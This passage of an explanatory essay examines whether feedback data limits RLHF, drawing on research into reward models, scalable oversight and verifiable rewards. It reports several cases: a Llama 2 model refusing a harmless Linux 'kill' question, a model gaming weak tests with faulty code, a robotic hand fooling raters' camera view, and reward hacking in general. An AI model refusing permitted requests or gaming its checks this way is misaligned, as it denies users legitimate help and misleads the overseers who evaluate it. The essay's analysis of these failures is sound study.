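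More computing power did reduce the model's habit of favouring longer answers. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, but on only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. The second figure then rose steadily while the first held. The data contained enough counterexamples for the model to learn from them over a long training run. If nearly all the labels had favoured length, more training would only have reinforced the habit.

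Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models and found that returns from extra compute diminished quickly. Sampling four answers per prompt from the policy instead of one helped, but sampling 16 added little more. Training on more prompts kept raising the reward, but performance barely changed. Larger policies gained less than smaller ones from the same reward model.

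Hou and colleagues suspect either errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the optimisation. One of their results suggests that the data isn't the only obstacle. When the reward model picked the best of several finished answers to reasoning problems, scores rose much more than when the policy trained on the same number of answers per prompt. The reward model could pick out better answers than the policy learned to write. Picking from several answers uses more computing per question, so the comparison isn't quite even, but better labels alone wouldn't close this gap.

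### Problems that correct labels would leave

Casper and colleagues sort the difficulties of RLHF by where they arise. They call a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Counting the entries in their list gives:

| Where the problem arises | Problems listed | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 10 | 4 |
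| Reward model | 5 | 4 |
| Policy | 6 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

Feedback has the most entries, but most are tractable, including careless raters, unrepresentative raters and deliberate sabotage. The reward model has the highest share of fundamental problems. For example, it can learn the wrong rule from correct labels, as it did with length, and training can exploit any remaining error, which leads to over-optimisation. A policy can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward is correct.

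The count doesn't measure how serious each problem is, and the boundaries between categories are debatable. For example, Casper and colleagues classify the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward function as a reward model problem. This is reasonable, because collecting more labels won't solve it while the reward model gives a response the same score for everyone. Someone who thinks data is the hardest part could still call it a feedback problem, since it begins with raters who want different things.

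Lambert and Calandra locate the trouble in how the parts of RLHF connect, a problem they call objective mismatch. The reward model learns to predict raters' choices, the policy learns to earn a high score, and the developer wants good results on separate tests or with real users. Each part can succeed by its own measure while the whole system fails. For example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to kill (stop) a Linux process, presumably because rewarding caution had taught it to refuse even a harmless use of "kill".

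This is a fair objection to treating RLHF as good labels followed by routine training, but it conflicts with the data explanation less than it seems to. Lambert and Calandra observe that reward models train on a fixed set of examples that doesn't match what users ask, and want developers to align the reward model with its intended use, particularly through how they collect preference data. A few comparisons in which a helpful answer about Linux beats a refusal would address that failure directly, but they wouldn't help a policy that can't learn the preferences its reward model already captures.

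### Work that people cannot check

Some researchers think the deeper problem is supervising work that people can't judge well, which the field calls scalable oversight. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another, people missed security flaws that an AI coding assistant had introduced.

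Casper and colleagues also describe a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image of the scene, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object. A second camera angle would probably have helped. They class such cases as tractable, but the general inability to evaluate hard tasks as fundamental, because it remains even when people have full information and plenty of time.

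These are all cases of bad feedback, as a defender of the data claim can point out, but the usual remedies don't work on them. Clearer guidelines won't help a rater who can't follow a proof, and ten such raters will often make the same mistake. Even if this counts as a data problem, money can't easily solve it, and it will affect more of a model's answers as the model becomes more capable than its raters.

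AI feedback helps only if the judge model detects what people miss. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI feedback as scalable but liable to inherit the judge model's biases. Labelling more pairs with the same model doesn't make each label more reliable.

### When a program or a model supplies the reward

Verifiable rewards remove the rater from the scoring. The ByteDance researchers compared three kinds of reward and found that automatic checks, such as running the code, were the most resistant to reward hacking. A model that compared answers with a known solution came next, and one that compared them with the best of several earlier attempts came last. They therefore began training with code, then added mathematics and later other tasks. They also kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, where hacking was less likely. Together, the two changes raised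 their average test score by 1.1 points over training on the original data.

People still choose the tasks and the tests. If the tests are too simple, a model can learn to pass them with faulty programs, as one did in the experiments on misleading answers. Flawed tests are usually easier to fix than flawed human labels, because a developer can add a test and run every program again, while relabelling 100,000 comparisons means paying for them a second time.

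Choosing the tasks can matter as much as choosing preference pairs. *HybridResearcher* (2026) describes training an AI agent to do research. A small selected set of tasks gave an overall score of 27.2%, compared with 21.0% for the full pool of 21,000, using the same training recipe. Reinforcement learning of this kind often has the model attempt each task several times and adjusts every reward to

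(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If all the attempts in a group succeed or all of them fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about which attempt was better. In the selected set, 71% of the groups had enough contrast to be useful, compared with 38% in the full pool. The model likewise learns nothing about a feature the developer cares about from a preference pair in which both answers share it.

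Developers who use AI scores face similar choices. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, used an existing reward model and no new human labels. Training on all the prompts from Anthropic's 2022 preference data made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

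These results support the claim only if "feedback data" includes prompts, tests and the principles given to an AI judge. That definition covers nearly everything except the training algorithm, so readers learn very little from the claim. If the term means only human labels, the claim applies to a smaller share of training each time a reliable check replaces those labels on a task. Delta learning reduces that share further, because developers can sometimes label useful pairs just by knowing which model wrote each answer.

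### Where the claim is strong and where it is weak

The claim is strongest for tone and personal advice. No program can test whether an answer is kind without being flattering, and the person asking may not know for months whether the advice was good. Larger reward models don't reliably predict such preferences better. An AI judge is cheaper than human raters, but its judgements of tact also depend on how it was trained, and a developer can't know whether people agree with them without comparing the two.

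Contested values are even harder to handle. A developer could have a perfect record of every rater's views on how a model should discuss abortion and still not know what the model should say, because people disagree. A constitution lets the developer state a position openly, but somebody has to decide what goes into it. More accurate labels would at least show whose views that decision leaves out.

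The claim is weak for mathematics problems with known answers, because a program can check millions of attempts. Good problems of the right difficulty are scarce, and writing them takes skill, but it doesn't require anyone to choose between two answers. The claim is stronger when the developer also wants a clear explanation, since a correct final answer is little evidence that a student could follow the working.

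Code with tests is similar, but only for what the tests cover. A program can pass them all and still contain a security flaw or be too confusing for a colleague to maintain. Developers can write automatic checks for some of these faults but need experienced reviewers for the rest.

Many requests mix the two kinds of task. For the craft-box plan, a simple check could confirm that an answer gives the loss as $6 a box, but it couldn't determine how much encouragement to offer someone about to spend their savings.
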